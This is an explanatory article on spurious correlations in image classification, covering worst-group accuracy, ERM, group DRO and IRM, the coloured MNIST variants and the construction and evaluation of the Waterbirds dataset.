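# Spurious correlation datasets in computer vision and their realism

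## What a spurious correlation is and how reliance on one is measured

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a label and a property of the data that does not define the label. The association holds in the examples a model learns from but may fail in the data it is later used on. In the usual example from image classification, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can do well by using the colour of the ground. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment, based on a real failure reported in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image-tagging service gave a photograph of a cow on an alpine pasture the tag "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its five most confident tags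 included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

Researchers study such failures with purpose-made datasets, which they describe using a few standard terms. The label is the correct answer for an image, here "cow" or "camel". The core feature is the property that defines the label, here the animal itself. A spurious attribute, such as the ground behind the animal, correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses the spurious attribute instead of the core feature. A group is the set of images that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two animals and two backgrounds make four groups. Cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority groups, which are rare in training because they break the usual pairing of animal and background.

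An ordinary test does not expose a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a toy problem. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three also work on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned position. Only test images that differ systematically from the training images can show which rule a network has learned, and the test's designers have to decide beforehand which difference matters.

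### A worked example

Take 1,000 invented training images in which animal and background agree 95 per cent of the time.

| | Grass | Sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Camel | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" uses only the background. It classifies 950 of the 1,000 images correctly, an average accuracy of 95 per cent. All 50 errors are cows on sand or camels on grass, and its accuracy in both of those groups is zero. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, is therefore zero.

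A second classifier relies mostly on the animal and gets 96 per cent right in the two large groups and 70 per cent in the two small ones. Its average accuracy is 94.7 per cent, slightly below the shortcut classifier's, but its worst-group accuracy is 70 per cent. Choosing by average accuracy would therefore favour the shortcut classifier, even though it cannot recognise a camel.

The 95 per cent figure measures only how often the label and attribute coincide. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that the difficulty of such a task also depends on how easily the model learns the attribute and the intended target. For example, a network that receives only greyscale images cannot use colour to predict the label, however strongly the two are correlated.

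### Noise, imbalance and useful context

A camel on grass labelled "camel" is a minority example, whereas a camel on sand labelled "cow" is label noise, an annotation error. The two are easy to confuse because a model that relies on the background has a high loss on both. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that many methods use high loss to find minority examples and so collect mislabelled images as well. They describe noise by a separate rate for each group, and in the worst case they examine, the errors are concentrated in the minority groups. Such errors in the test set also distort the measured accuracy. If five of the 25 test images labelled "camel" with a grass background actually show cows, a perfect classifier scores 80 per cent on that group.

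Class imbalance is a different defect from spurious correlation. If a dataset has 900 cows and 100 camels, with half of each on grass, the background carries no information about the animal, but a classifier that always answers "cow" is right 90 per cent of the time. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) classify imbalance as one of several kinds of shift and note that a dataset often contains more than one.

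Helpful context is harder to distinguish from a spurious correlation. Suppose haze blurs a photograph of a camel in a desert until the animal's outline fits a cow equally well. On the counts in the table, sand makes "camel" 19 times as likely as "cow", so a classifier that ignored the background would lose good evidence. But if an equally blurred camel is standing in a zoo meadow, the same reasoning gives odds of 19 to 1 for "cow". The background is now misleading because the classifier has to handle different photographs, although camels and deserts are the same as before.

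Published definitions vary in how well they fit this case. The survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label, but the desert does predict the label in the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Statisticians use the term for a correlation that is not causal, but that meaning is rare in machine learning. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, coded 287 papers and found that only 12 defined the term causally. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise; 104 called it irrelevant to the task, 80 harmful and 53 unlike what a human would use, with some papers in more than one category. Bell and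 Wang also observe that authors rarely specify which data a correlation must generalise to, even though no correlation holds under every conceivable change.

Whether an attribute is spurious depends on the meaning of the label, and whether relying on it is a fault depends on the images the classifier will be used on, so it seems best to judge the two separately. A desert background is spurious for the label "camel", for example, because living in a desert does not make an animal a camel. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives a driving example in which the behaviour of another car should sometimes be ignored and sometimes used. An autonomous car should not run a red light because the car in the next lane does, but if that car brakes, the cause may be a pedestrian whom the autonomous car cannot see. *Adaptive Contextual Perception* (2023) gives the example of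 a keyboard that looks like a white blob on its own but is obvious in its surroundings. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object for such reasons to treating every frequent pairing of object and background as harmful, and they find that suppressing the background lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) offers a practical criterion, which counts a feature as harmful if it alone triggers the class when the object is absent, as when a classifier answers "hummingbird" to an empty bird feeder.

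Experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, show that background context can both help and mislead a model. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), models trained only on backgrounds reached about 40 to 50 per cent accuracy on a nine-class version, where guessing gives 11 per cent. The paper also defines a "background gap", the accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class minus the accuracy on objects pasted onto random ones. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) replaced these two conditions with a graded scale of mismatch and tested 35 models. Putting an object on a plain or noise background lowered accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the original photograph, so natural context was helping. Accuracy also fell steadily as backgrounds became less related to the object, by 9 to 19 points from the most related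 to the least. With the object erased altogether, six representative models still picked the right category 13.3 per cent of the time on average.

### Training objectives

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

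Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong or low-confidence prediction. The sum can be regrouped as an average of the four group losses, weighted by each group's share of the data. In the cow and camel table, the minority groups have a combined weight of 0.05. If grass is easier to learn than the shape of a cow, a model trained with ERM may rely on grass, because learning the shape as well would reduce the average loss only slightly.

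Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, started from a different demand, that the model should do well under any subpopulation shift, meaning any change between training and test in how common each group is. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term, so the worst possible mixture of groups consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. The demand therefore reduces to

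$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{worst}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups and $P_g$ the distribution of images in group $g$. If the loss simply counts errors, the background rule has an average loss of 0.05 and a worst-group loss of 1.

Reweighting still averages over all examples but gives more weight to those from rare groups or classes, commonly in inverse proportion to group size. In the table, each camel on grass would count 19 times as much as each camel on sand. The four groups then contribute equally, and the background rule's accuracy drops from 95 to 50 per cent.

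Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) directly optimises the worst-group objective. During training it keeps a weight for every group and raises the weights of groups with high loss, so that updates concentrate on the groups where the model currently does worst. A small group that turns out to be easy does not keep a high weight just because it is small.

On a language task, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 66.4 per cent for ERM, 64.8 for reweighting and 77.7 for group DRO. But a large network can fit every training image, which brings its loss close to zero in all groups and satisfies all of these objectives at once. With standard settings, group DRO gained less than one point over ERM on two of their three datasets. The large gains came only with strong regularisation, meaning a heavy penalty on large parameters or an early stop to training. In *An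 Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that discarding majority examples works in such large networks but giving the minority more weight does not. Cutting every group in the table to 25 would discard 900 of the 1,000 images.

### Four ways to obtain a correlation

The simplest way to put a correlation into a dataset is to edit the images, as Arjovsky and colleagues did when they coloured handwritten digits so that colour went with the label. The experimenter can then set the exact strength of the correlation, reverse it at test time, and produce several environments, which are sets of examples that each come from one condition with a fixed strength of correlation. In Arjovsky and colleagues' cow example, the environments are two countries, one where 80 per cent of cows stand on pasture and one where 90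 per cent do. The drawback of colouring digits is that the task doesn't resemble any that people need to solve, and *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) calls the coloured digits over-simplistic for this reason.

Compositing cuts an object out of one photograph and pastes it onto another, as in Waterbirds, a set of birds on land and water backgrounds. The experimenter controls the proportion of each object-background pairing, and every pixel comes from a camera, but pasting introduces visible seams and odd sizes and positions that a model may react to. Bersch and colleagues report a decline that persisted in all 35 models after they allowed for placement, scale and the sharpness of the pasted edge.

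Researchers can also generate images with a text-to-image model, as Lynch and colleagues did for their pictures of dogs. The prompt names the breed and the location, so they can produce any pairing in any quantity. But this control depends on the generator following the prompt, and theirs sometimes left out part of it. They ran a captioning model over the output and dropped images whose captions lacked key words such as "dog".

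The remaining option is to select real photographs in which the correlation already exists. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 such correlations, including one that leads models to describe a person walking with ski poles as skiing. Because researchers do not control what these photographs contain, they cannot say what caused a failure. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. Its error was 19.06 per cent at familiar sites and 41.04 per cent at new ones. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error still more than doubled, from 8.14 to 19.56 per cent, so the wider scenery cannot explain the whole gap. Lynch and colleagues add that several collections of real photographs group images by environment without correlating environment with label, and so may not test for a spurious correlation.

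Painting, compositing and generating images all create synthetic shortcuts, which are correlations that the dataset's makers put in. The wildlife camera photographs have a natural shift, which is a difference between training and test data caused by how people took or collected real photographs.

### What "realistic" can mean

Calling one of these datasets realistic may mean that its images look real, that its correlation arises in the world, or that the experimenter works with only the information a practitioner would have. A dataset can be realistic in one sense but not another. The generated images of dogs look like photographs, but in one version 97 per cent of the bulldogs in a training environment stand in a jungle, which is not true of any real bulldog population. Conversely, a cue that looks as if an experimenter added it can come from hospital routine. Bell and Wang recount a study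 of chest X-rays in which a network meant to detect pneumonia had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame.

Information is the easiest of these to overlook because it isn't visible in the images. In their work on group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues assume that every training image has a group label, so someone must have identified the spurious attribute and annotated it in every image. Jo and colleagues consider this unrealistic and assume group labels only for a small validation set, the held-out images that researchers use to choose among models. Even a small set requires someone to know which attribute to annotate. Before anyone had examined what the pneumonia network was responding to, a hospital would have had little reason to record where the token was.

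## Coloured digit datasets

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Two kinds of dataset made by colouring these images are both called Coloured MNIST, but scores on the two are not comparable. The version by Arjovsky and colleagues has two classes and two colours, and a quarter of its images have deliberately wrong labels. The other, slightly older kind gives each of the ten digits its own colour and leaves the labels unchanged.

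### Two classes and two colours

Arjovsky and colleagues first gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped that label with a probability of 25 per cent to produce the final label, which a classifier has to predict. Finally, they coloured the digit to match the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but swapped the colour with a probability that depended on the environment. It was 20 per cent in the first training environment, 10 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the test environment. In training, a 7 usually has the label 1 and is usually red. A quarter of the 7s have the label 0, and most of those are green.

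The flips and the colour errors are independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the share of images of each type. When the two training environments are pooled in equal parts, colour does not match the label in 15 per cent of images.

| Shape matches final label | Colour matches final label | Training (%) | Test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75 | 7.5 |
| No | Yes | 21.25 | 2.5 |
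| Yes | No | 11.25 | 67.5 |
| No | No | 3.75 | 22.5 |

A classifier that reads every digit correctly but ignores colour is right in the first and third rows, which make up 75 per cent of images in both training and test. No classifier can do better from shape alone, because the drawing does not show whether its label was flipped. A rule that uses only colour is right in the first two rows, which make up 85 per cent of the training images and 10 per cent of the test images. Even with both cues available, the most accurate policy in training is to follow colour on every image, because colour is right about 65 per cent of the time when the two conflict.

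Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on this task and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible shape rule | 75 | 75 |

The ERM network's training accuracy exceeded the 85 per cent that shape and colour together allow, which suggests that it had also memorised some training images. Its test accuracy was far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The greyscale network serves as an oracle, meaning a comparison that uses knowledge the other methods lack, because removing the colour requires already knowing that colour is the problem. Its accuracy of 73.0 per cent corresponds to putting about 96 per cent of the digits in the correct half.

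### The invariance idea and its penalty

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method the dataset was made to test, uses the difference between the two training environments. It searches for a representation of the image, meaning a set of features computed from it, for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Colour does not meet this condition, because a red image has the label 1 about 80 per cent of the time in the first environment and 90 per cent in the second. Shape meets it, because the best prediction from shape is the same in both environments and is correct 75 per cent of the time.

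Searching for such a representation directly is hard, because each candidate requires solving a separate optimisation problem in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, $R^e$ is its average loss in environment $e$, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier on its output, fixed at 1. If scaling the network's output up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative with respect to $w$ is not zero there and adds a penalty. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

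For example, suppose the labels are −1 and 1 and the loss is half the squared error. A colour-only predictor outputs $a$ for red and $-a$ for green. The best $a$ is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so ERM would give 0.7. At that value the derivative is 0.07 in the first environment, where the predictor is too confident, and −0.07 in the second, where it is not confident enough. A shape-only predictor with outputs of 0.5 and −0.5 has a derivative of zero in both. Summed over the two environments, the colour predictor has a lower loss than the shape predictor, 0.51 against 0.75, but it also has a penalty of $0.0098\lambda$, which outweighs this advantage once $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.

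The 66.9 per cent figure is favourable to IRM because of how the settings were chosen. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that Arjovsky and colleagues tried many random settings for IRMv1 and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, but chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods over the same range of random settings, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss on this task. But the IRMv1 network that best met its own training objective had a higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who made the DomainBed test suite, also noted how much IRM's results depend on the choice of $\lambda$.

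Success on this task also does not distinguish IRM from other approaches. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that methods that make the features of each class look alike across environments could in principle solve it equally well, because the mix of digits happens to be the same in all three environments. Those methods would fail if one environment had more 7s than another.

### Whether the colour is spurious

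Colour is called spurious even though it predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the colour after flipping some of the labels, so colour carries information about the flip that shape lacks. A 7 whose label was flipped to 0 has the same shape as any other 7, but in training it is probably green. Shape is not quite a core feature, since it determines the final label in only three images out of four.

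Relying on colour is a fault here only because the test environment reverses its relationship with the label. The colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule whenever colour disagrees with the label less than 25 per cent of the time. A classifier that will only see disagreement rates between 0.1 and 0.2 should therefore use colour, and IRM would reduce its accuracy by more than ten points. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, state a condition under which ignoring such a cue gives the best worst-case performance. For every environment the classifier might face, there must be another possible environment where the useful features are the same but the cue is uninformative. Their example is a dog on grass, which could be photographed again under the same light in front of a green screen. If the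 classifier will only see animals in their natural habitats, no such environment exists and the background remains worth using. For the digits, the corresponding environment is one where colour disagrees with the label half the time.

The label noise also affects how closely the task resembles ordinary image classification. The IRM paper ends with an invented conversation between two students, one of whom argues that people produce most image labels by looking at the image, so the relation between picture and label is often stable. If some rule also makes no errors in any environment, aiming for zero training error is a sensible way to find it, and ERM may do well given enough environments. No such rule exists for the coloured digits, because 25 per cent of their labels are flipped.

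Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, tested how much this choice matters by making similar red and green digits in four ways. The first was the original recipe, in which the colour follows the final label. In the second, they kept the true labels, picked colours at random, and discarded most images whose colour did not match. In both versions, colour agreed with the label in 90 and 80 per cent of images in the two training environments and 10 per cent in the test environment. ERM and IRM performed about equally well on the second version with 1,000 to 60,000 training images, but IRM did much better than ERM on the original at every size.

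In the third version, the colour depended on whether the label had been flipped, not on the label itself. A network can then use colour to decide whether to reverse its reading of the digit, which makes its predictions worse when the colours reverse at test. ERM had an error of 70 per cent, while IRM had an error of 45 per cent, only slightly better than guessing. The fourth version mixed the first and third recipes, and IRM again outperformed ERM. Whether IRM has any advantage depends on the recipe, which can't be identified from a single picture. Ahuja and colleagues note that many datasets with human labels may lack the original's structure, in which the label causes the cue.

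### The two-bit model

Kamath and colleagues reduced the coloured digits to two bits so they could calculate exactly what IRM would learn. The label $Y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, stands for the digit's shape and differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$. The second, $X_2$, stands for colour and differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta$. An environment is a pair $(\alpha, \beta)$, so the original task has training environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) and a test environment (0.25, 0.9). IRM and the practical version with its penalty at full strength both learn to predict the label from shape in this task.

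They then changed the training environments to (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25). Shape now predicts the label correctly 90 per cent of the time and colour 80 or 75 per cent, so the task looks easier. The predictions of ERM, ideal IRM and the practical version all follow shape and differ only in confidence. The table gives their losses, with (0.1, 0.9) as the test environment.

| Predictor | Loss on (0.1, 0.2) | Loss on (0.1, 0.25) | Loss on test (0.1, 0.9) |
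|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version does worse than ERM at test because it depends on colour even more than ERM does. The cause is that a predictor can use colour and still have zero penalty. With squared error, the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero whenever the average of the squared output equals the average of the output times the label. This is true of the shape rule, but also of a predictor that always takes its sign from shape and whose output has a size of 0.9557 when shape and colour agree and 0.2943 when they conflict. For this second predictor, both averages equal $0.8307 - 0.6614\beta$, so the penalty is zero in every environment of this family. For $\beta$ below about 0.28, it also has a lower loss than the shape rule, so the method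 selects it. Kamath and colleagues showed that adding more training environments in that range changes nothing, and that raising $\lambda$ moves the solution further towards colour.

The failure was milder with real networks on real coloured digits. IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM on the new environments, where the two had about the same test loss. IRMv1 did worse when Kamath and colleagues used a network that processed the greyscale digit and the overall colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model. Accuracy would not have exposed the problem in the two-bit case, because all three predictors make the same choices and are right 90 per cent of the time.

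A toy problem suits this kind of result because one worked counterexample, even with unrealistic images, is enough to refute the general claim that the penalty finds invariant predictors.

### How the test colours affect the ranking

Later methods in the IRM family mostly kept the original test environment, where colour is wrong 90 per cent of the time. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested the same trained networks in 19 environments, where colour was wrong between 5 and 95 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, IRM-Game, which trains a separate predictor for each environment and averages them, came first. Fishr, which penalises differences between environments in how the gradients vary, came second, and the original IRMv1 came last. Below about 40 per cent, the order reversed completely. A method that has learned to use colour backwards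 would score well at 90 per cent and badly at 10 per cent, so a single extreme test environment can't distinguish it from a method that ignores colour.

Zhang and colleagues propose reporting the average over all 19 rates and the gap between the best and the worst. ERM averaged 49.2 per cent with a gap of 90.7 points. A pure colour rule would average 50 per cent with a gap of 90 points, so the ERM network is almost indistinguishable from a pure colour rule on these measures. IRMv1 averaged 67.1 per cent with a gap of 3.4 points, and IRM-Game averaged 65.7 per cent with a gap of 8.8 points.

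Much of the remaining difference between methods came from the batch size used in training. Following the original code, most researchers had computed each update from all 50,000 training images. When Zhang and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images, all seven existing methods they tested improved, to between 67.7 and 68.8 per cent, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3 points. The greyscale network reached 73.4 per cent. This range is narrow for seven methods with quite different motivations, and it seems doubtful that the task can still be used to rank them.

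### Ten digits in ten colours

The ten-class datasets have no label noise, so shape predicts the label perfectly and a network could in principle ignore colour without losing accuracy. They usually have a single training set instead of several environments. Colour in the test set is random instead of reversed, so a rule that uses only colour scores 10 per cent.

Researchers have controlled the strength of the correlation in two ways. One is to vary the spread of each digit's colours. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) gave each digit a mean colour and drew the colour of each training image from a normal distribution around it. The variance ranged from 0.02 to 0.05, with smaller values linking colour and digit more tightly. No fixed share of images was given a mismatched colour. A network trained without debiasing confused digits whose mean colours were close, such as the 1s (teal) and the 3s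 (a similar greenish blue). The paper's debiasing method did about as well as converting every image to greyscale. *REPAIR* (2019) also varied the spread of the colours, and found that a network trained on strongly coloured digits performed poorly on the original greyscale ones.

The more common design fixes the share of images that conform to the pairing. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) coloured the background instead of the digit to make Biased MNIST. Each image got its digit's assigned colour with a probability between 0.99 and 0.999, and otherwise one of the other nine. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) coloured the digit itself and made 95 to 99.5 per cent of images conform. *CosFairNet* (2024), which uses the same range, lists 54,751 conforming images and 249 others at its most extreme setting. Ten digits and ten colours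 give 90 minority groups, so each has fewer than three images on average.

The table shows accuracy at test, where digit and colour are unrelated. Learning from Failure (LfF) is the method that Nam and colleagues propose.

| Conforming in training (%) | ERM, coloured digit | LfF, coloured digit | Group DRO, coloured digit | ERM, coloured background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 77.6 | 85.4 | 84.5 | |
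| 98 | 62.3 | 80.5 | 76.3 | |
| 99 | 50.3 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 89.1 |
| 99.5 | 35.3 | 63.4 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| 99.7 | | | | 33.4 |
| 99.9 | | | | 10.4 |

On Biased MNIST, ERM scored 100 per cent at every correlation strength when the test images had the same correlation as the training images, including the strength at which it otherwise scored 10.4. The two ERM columns also show that the conforming share does not determine accuracy by itself. At 99.5 per cent, ERM scored 72.1 on coloured backgrounds and 35.3 on coloured digits. The experiments used different networks as well as different colouring, so it is unclear which explains the gap.

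Another experiment by Nam and colleagues seems more informative than any of these scores. They took coloured digits with 99 per cent conforming and trained the network to name the colour instead of the digit, which made the digit the spurious attribute. Test accuracy was 99.97 per cent, against 50.34 for naming the digit. Although the correlation is equally strong in both directions, only colour became a shortcut. They conclude that a spurious attribute does harm when it is easier to learn than the core feature. The training curves fit this explanation. When colour was the shortcut, the loss on conforming images fell quickly to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it fell.

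LfF relies on that delay. It trains two networks side by side. The loss for the first puts extra emphasis on images it already classifies with confidence, which pushes it towards whatever rule is easiest. The second trains on all images with the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the first network's loss on an image and $\ell_D$ the second's. If the first network has a loss of 5 on a green 7 and the second a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.91. For a typical conforming image, with losses of 0.01 and 0.5, it is 0.02.

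LfF assumes that the easy attribute is the wrong one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that LfF fails if colour is the task and the digit is the cue. So although LfF needs no colour labels, someone must still know that the harder feature is the one that matters. LfF also has a drawback that is not visible in the table. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) reports accuracy separately for conforming images and finds it much lower with LfF than with other methods, because the weighting neglects those images. The same paper compared coloured digits with coloured backgrounds and found that another method, PGI, did very well on coloured digits but was inconsistent across the two versions. A method's score can evidently depend on where in the image the colour is.

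### Digits joined to objects

Colour is an unusual cue because converting an image to greyscale removes it completely. The "dominoes" data of Shah and colleagues (2020) avoid this by joining a digit and a photograph of an object into one image, so that both cues are shapes, one much simpler than the other. Zhang and colleagues used a similar dataset, CIFAR-MNIST, in which the object defines the label and the digit is the spurious attribute. They set the strength of the correlation as in the two-colour task. ERM's accuracy averaged 40.4 per cent across the test environments, with a gap of 85.5 points between the best and the worst. IRMv1 averaged 61.5 per cent, with a gap of 7.2 points. The failure therefore also occurs when the spurious cue is a digit, provided the digit is easier to recognise than the object beside it.

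Experiments with coloured digits show that networks prefer an easier cue to a harder one when both fit the training data, and the swapped task of Nam and colleagues comes close to isolating the reason. They cannot show how often this happens in photographs, because the experimenters choose how easy the cue is and how strongly it correlates with the label. There is some reason to expect weaker effects elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also tested PACS, a collection of objects in several visual styles, such as photographs and sketches, with no planted cue. ERM averaged 70.0 per cent on PACS and IRMv1 68.9, whereas IRMv1 had led ERM by 19 points on the two-colour digits with the same small-batch training.

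Researchers still used coloured digits in 2026 as one test among several. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tree-shaped network that sends each training image down an "easy" or a "hard" branch, depending on whether the network has classified it correctly. Garg and colleagues test it on coloured digits, Waterbirds, celebrity faces, skin lesions and another digit set. Planted colours are convenient here because the experimenter knows which images are the exceptions. Of the digits with a conflicting colour, 84 per cent ended up in hard branches. In the results the paper collects for group DRO, worst-group accuracy is lower on coloured digits (78.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points) than on Waterbirds (90.7 per cent) or the faces (89.3 per cent).

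*Learning Not to Learn* also points out that planted colour, unlike many real cues, has nothing to do with which digit someone wrote, so a network loses nothing by discarding it. The same paper trained networks to recognise gender from photographs of actors in which the women were under 30 and the men 40 or older. Removing information about age raised test accuracy only from 84.4 to 86.7 per cent. The paper attributes the small gain to age and gender not being fully independent in faces, so that removing information about age also removes some of what the network needs to recognise gender.

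## Waterbirds and the flaws in its construction

Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs for testing whether an image classifier relies on the background. The label is the kind of bird, waterbird or landbird, and the spurious attribute is the background, water or land. Sagawa and colleagues made it to test group DRO. Researchers were still using it in 2026, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. As with the coloured digits, the makers set the strength of the correlation.

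### Construction

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has a species name and a segmentation mask, which marks the bird's pixels. The backgrounds come from Places, a much larger collection of photographs sorted by type of scene.

Sagawa and colleagues first divided the species into waterbirds and landbirds. Their waterbirds are seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and a group they call waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon). These make up 43 of the 200 species, and the rest are landbirds. They classified species by type of bird, not habitat, so the belted kingfisher counts as a landbird even though it lives by catching fish.

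They then used the masks to cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. The water scenes come from the Places categories "ocean" and "natural lake", and the land scenes from "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest". In the training set of 4,795 images, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds on land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. If those 56 are 5 per cent of the waterbirds, the groups have roughly the following sizes.

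| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbird | 185 | 3,490 |

Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so the dataset combines a spurious correlation with class imbalance.

Sagawa and colleagues also released the script that generates the images. They warn that rerunning it produces a different dataset because the random choices differ. Two teams will therefore test on the same images only if both download the released copy.

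### The balanced test set and the weighted average

The validation set is the remaining fifth of CUB's official training photographs, about 1,200 images, and the test set is CUB's 5,794 official test photographs. In both sets, half of each class is on water and half on land.

Sagawa and colleagues split the validation set evenly between backgrounds mainly to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. With the 95 per cent pairing, the set would have had about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single mistake would have changed that group's accuracy by seven percentage points. The even split gives about 140, so one mistake changes it by less than one point. They also wanted stable settings for comparing ERM, reweighting and group DRO, and expected tuning on a skewed validation set to be harder and noisier. They acknowledge that a typical user would take a validation set from the training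 data, so it would be skewed too. *ExMap* (2024) also warns of the shift between the training images and the more balanced validation and test images.

The test set is balanced, so a plain average over it would reflect a different mix of images from the training set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore calculate the accuracy in each group and average the four figures, weighting each by the group's share of the training data. The effect is easiest to see in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which reports an ERM network's accuracy in each group.

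| Group | Test accuracy (%) | Weight in the average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.3 | 73 |
| Waterbird on water | 96.3 | 22 |
| Landbird on water | 73.3 | 4 |
| Waterbird on land | 72.6 | 1 |

The weighted average is 97.3 per cent. A plain average over the test images would be about 86 per cent, because half of them belong to the two groups on which the network is less accurate. An average accuracy on Waterbirds is therefore meaningful only if the paper states which calculation it used.

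### First results

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, starting from weights pretrained on other images. They compared ERM and group DRO under three training regimes.

| Regime | ERM, average (%) | ERM, worst group (%) | Group DRO, average (%) | Group DRO, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 300 passes through the data | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
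| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping, one pass | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

In the standard regime, both methods classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. ERM still misclassified 40 per cent of the test images in its worst group, so it had fitted the rare training images without generalising well to new ones. Group DRO did better even with these settings.

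The early-stopped ERM network is the clearest case of a shortcut. Its average accuracy was 93.8 per cent and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7 per cent, close to the 95 and zero per cent of a rule that uses only the background. After one pass through the training data, it had learned the backgrounds but little about the birds. Group DRO with the same early stopping reached 86.0 per cent in its worst group, but its average accuracy was about four points lower than under the standard regime.

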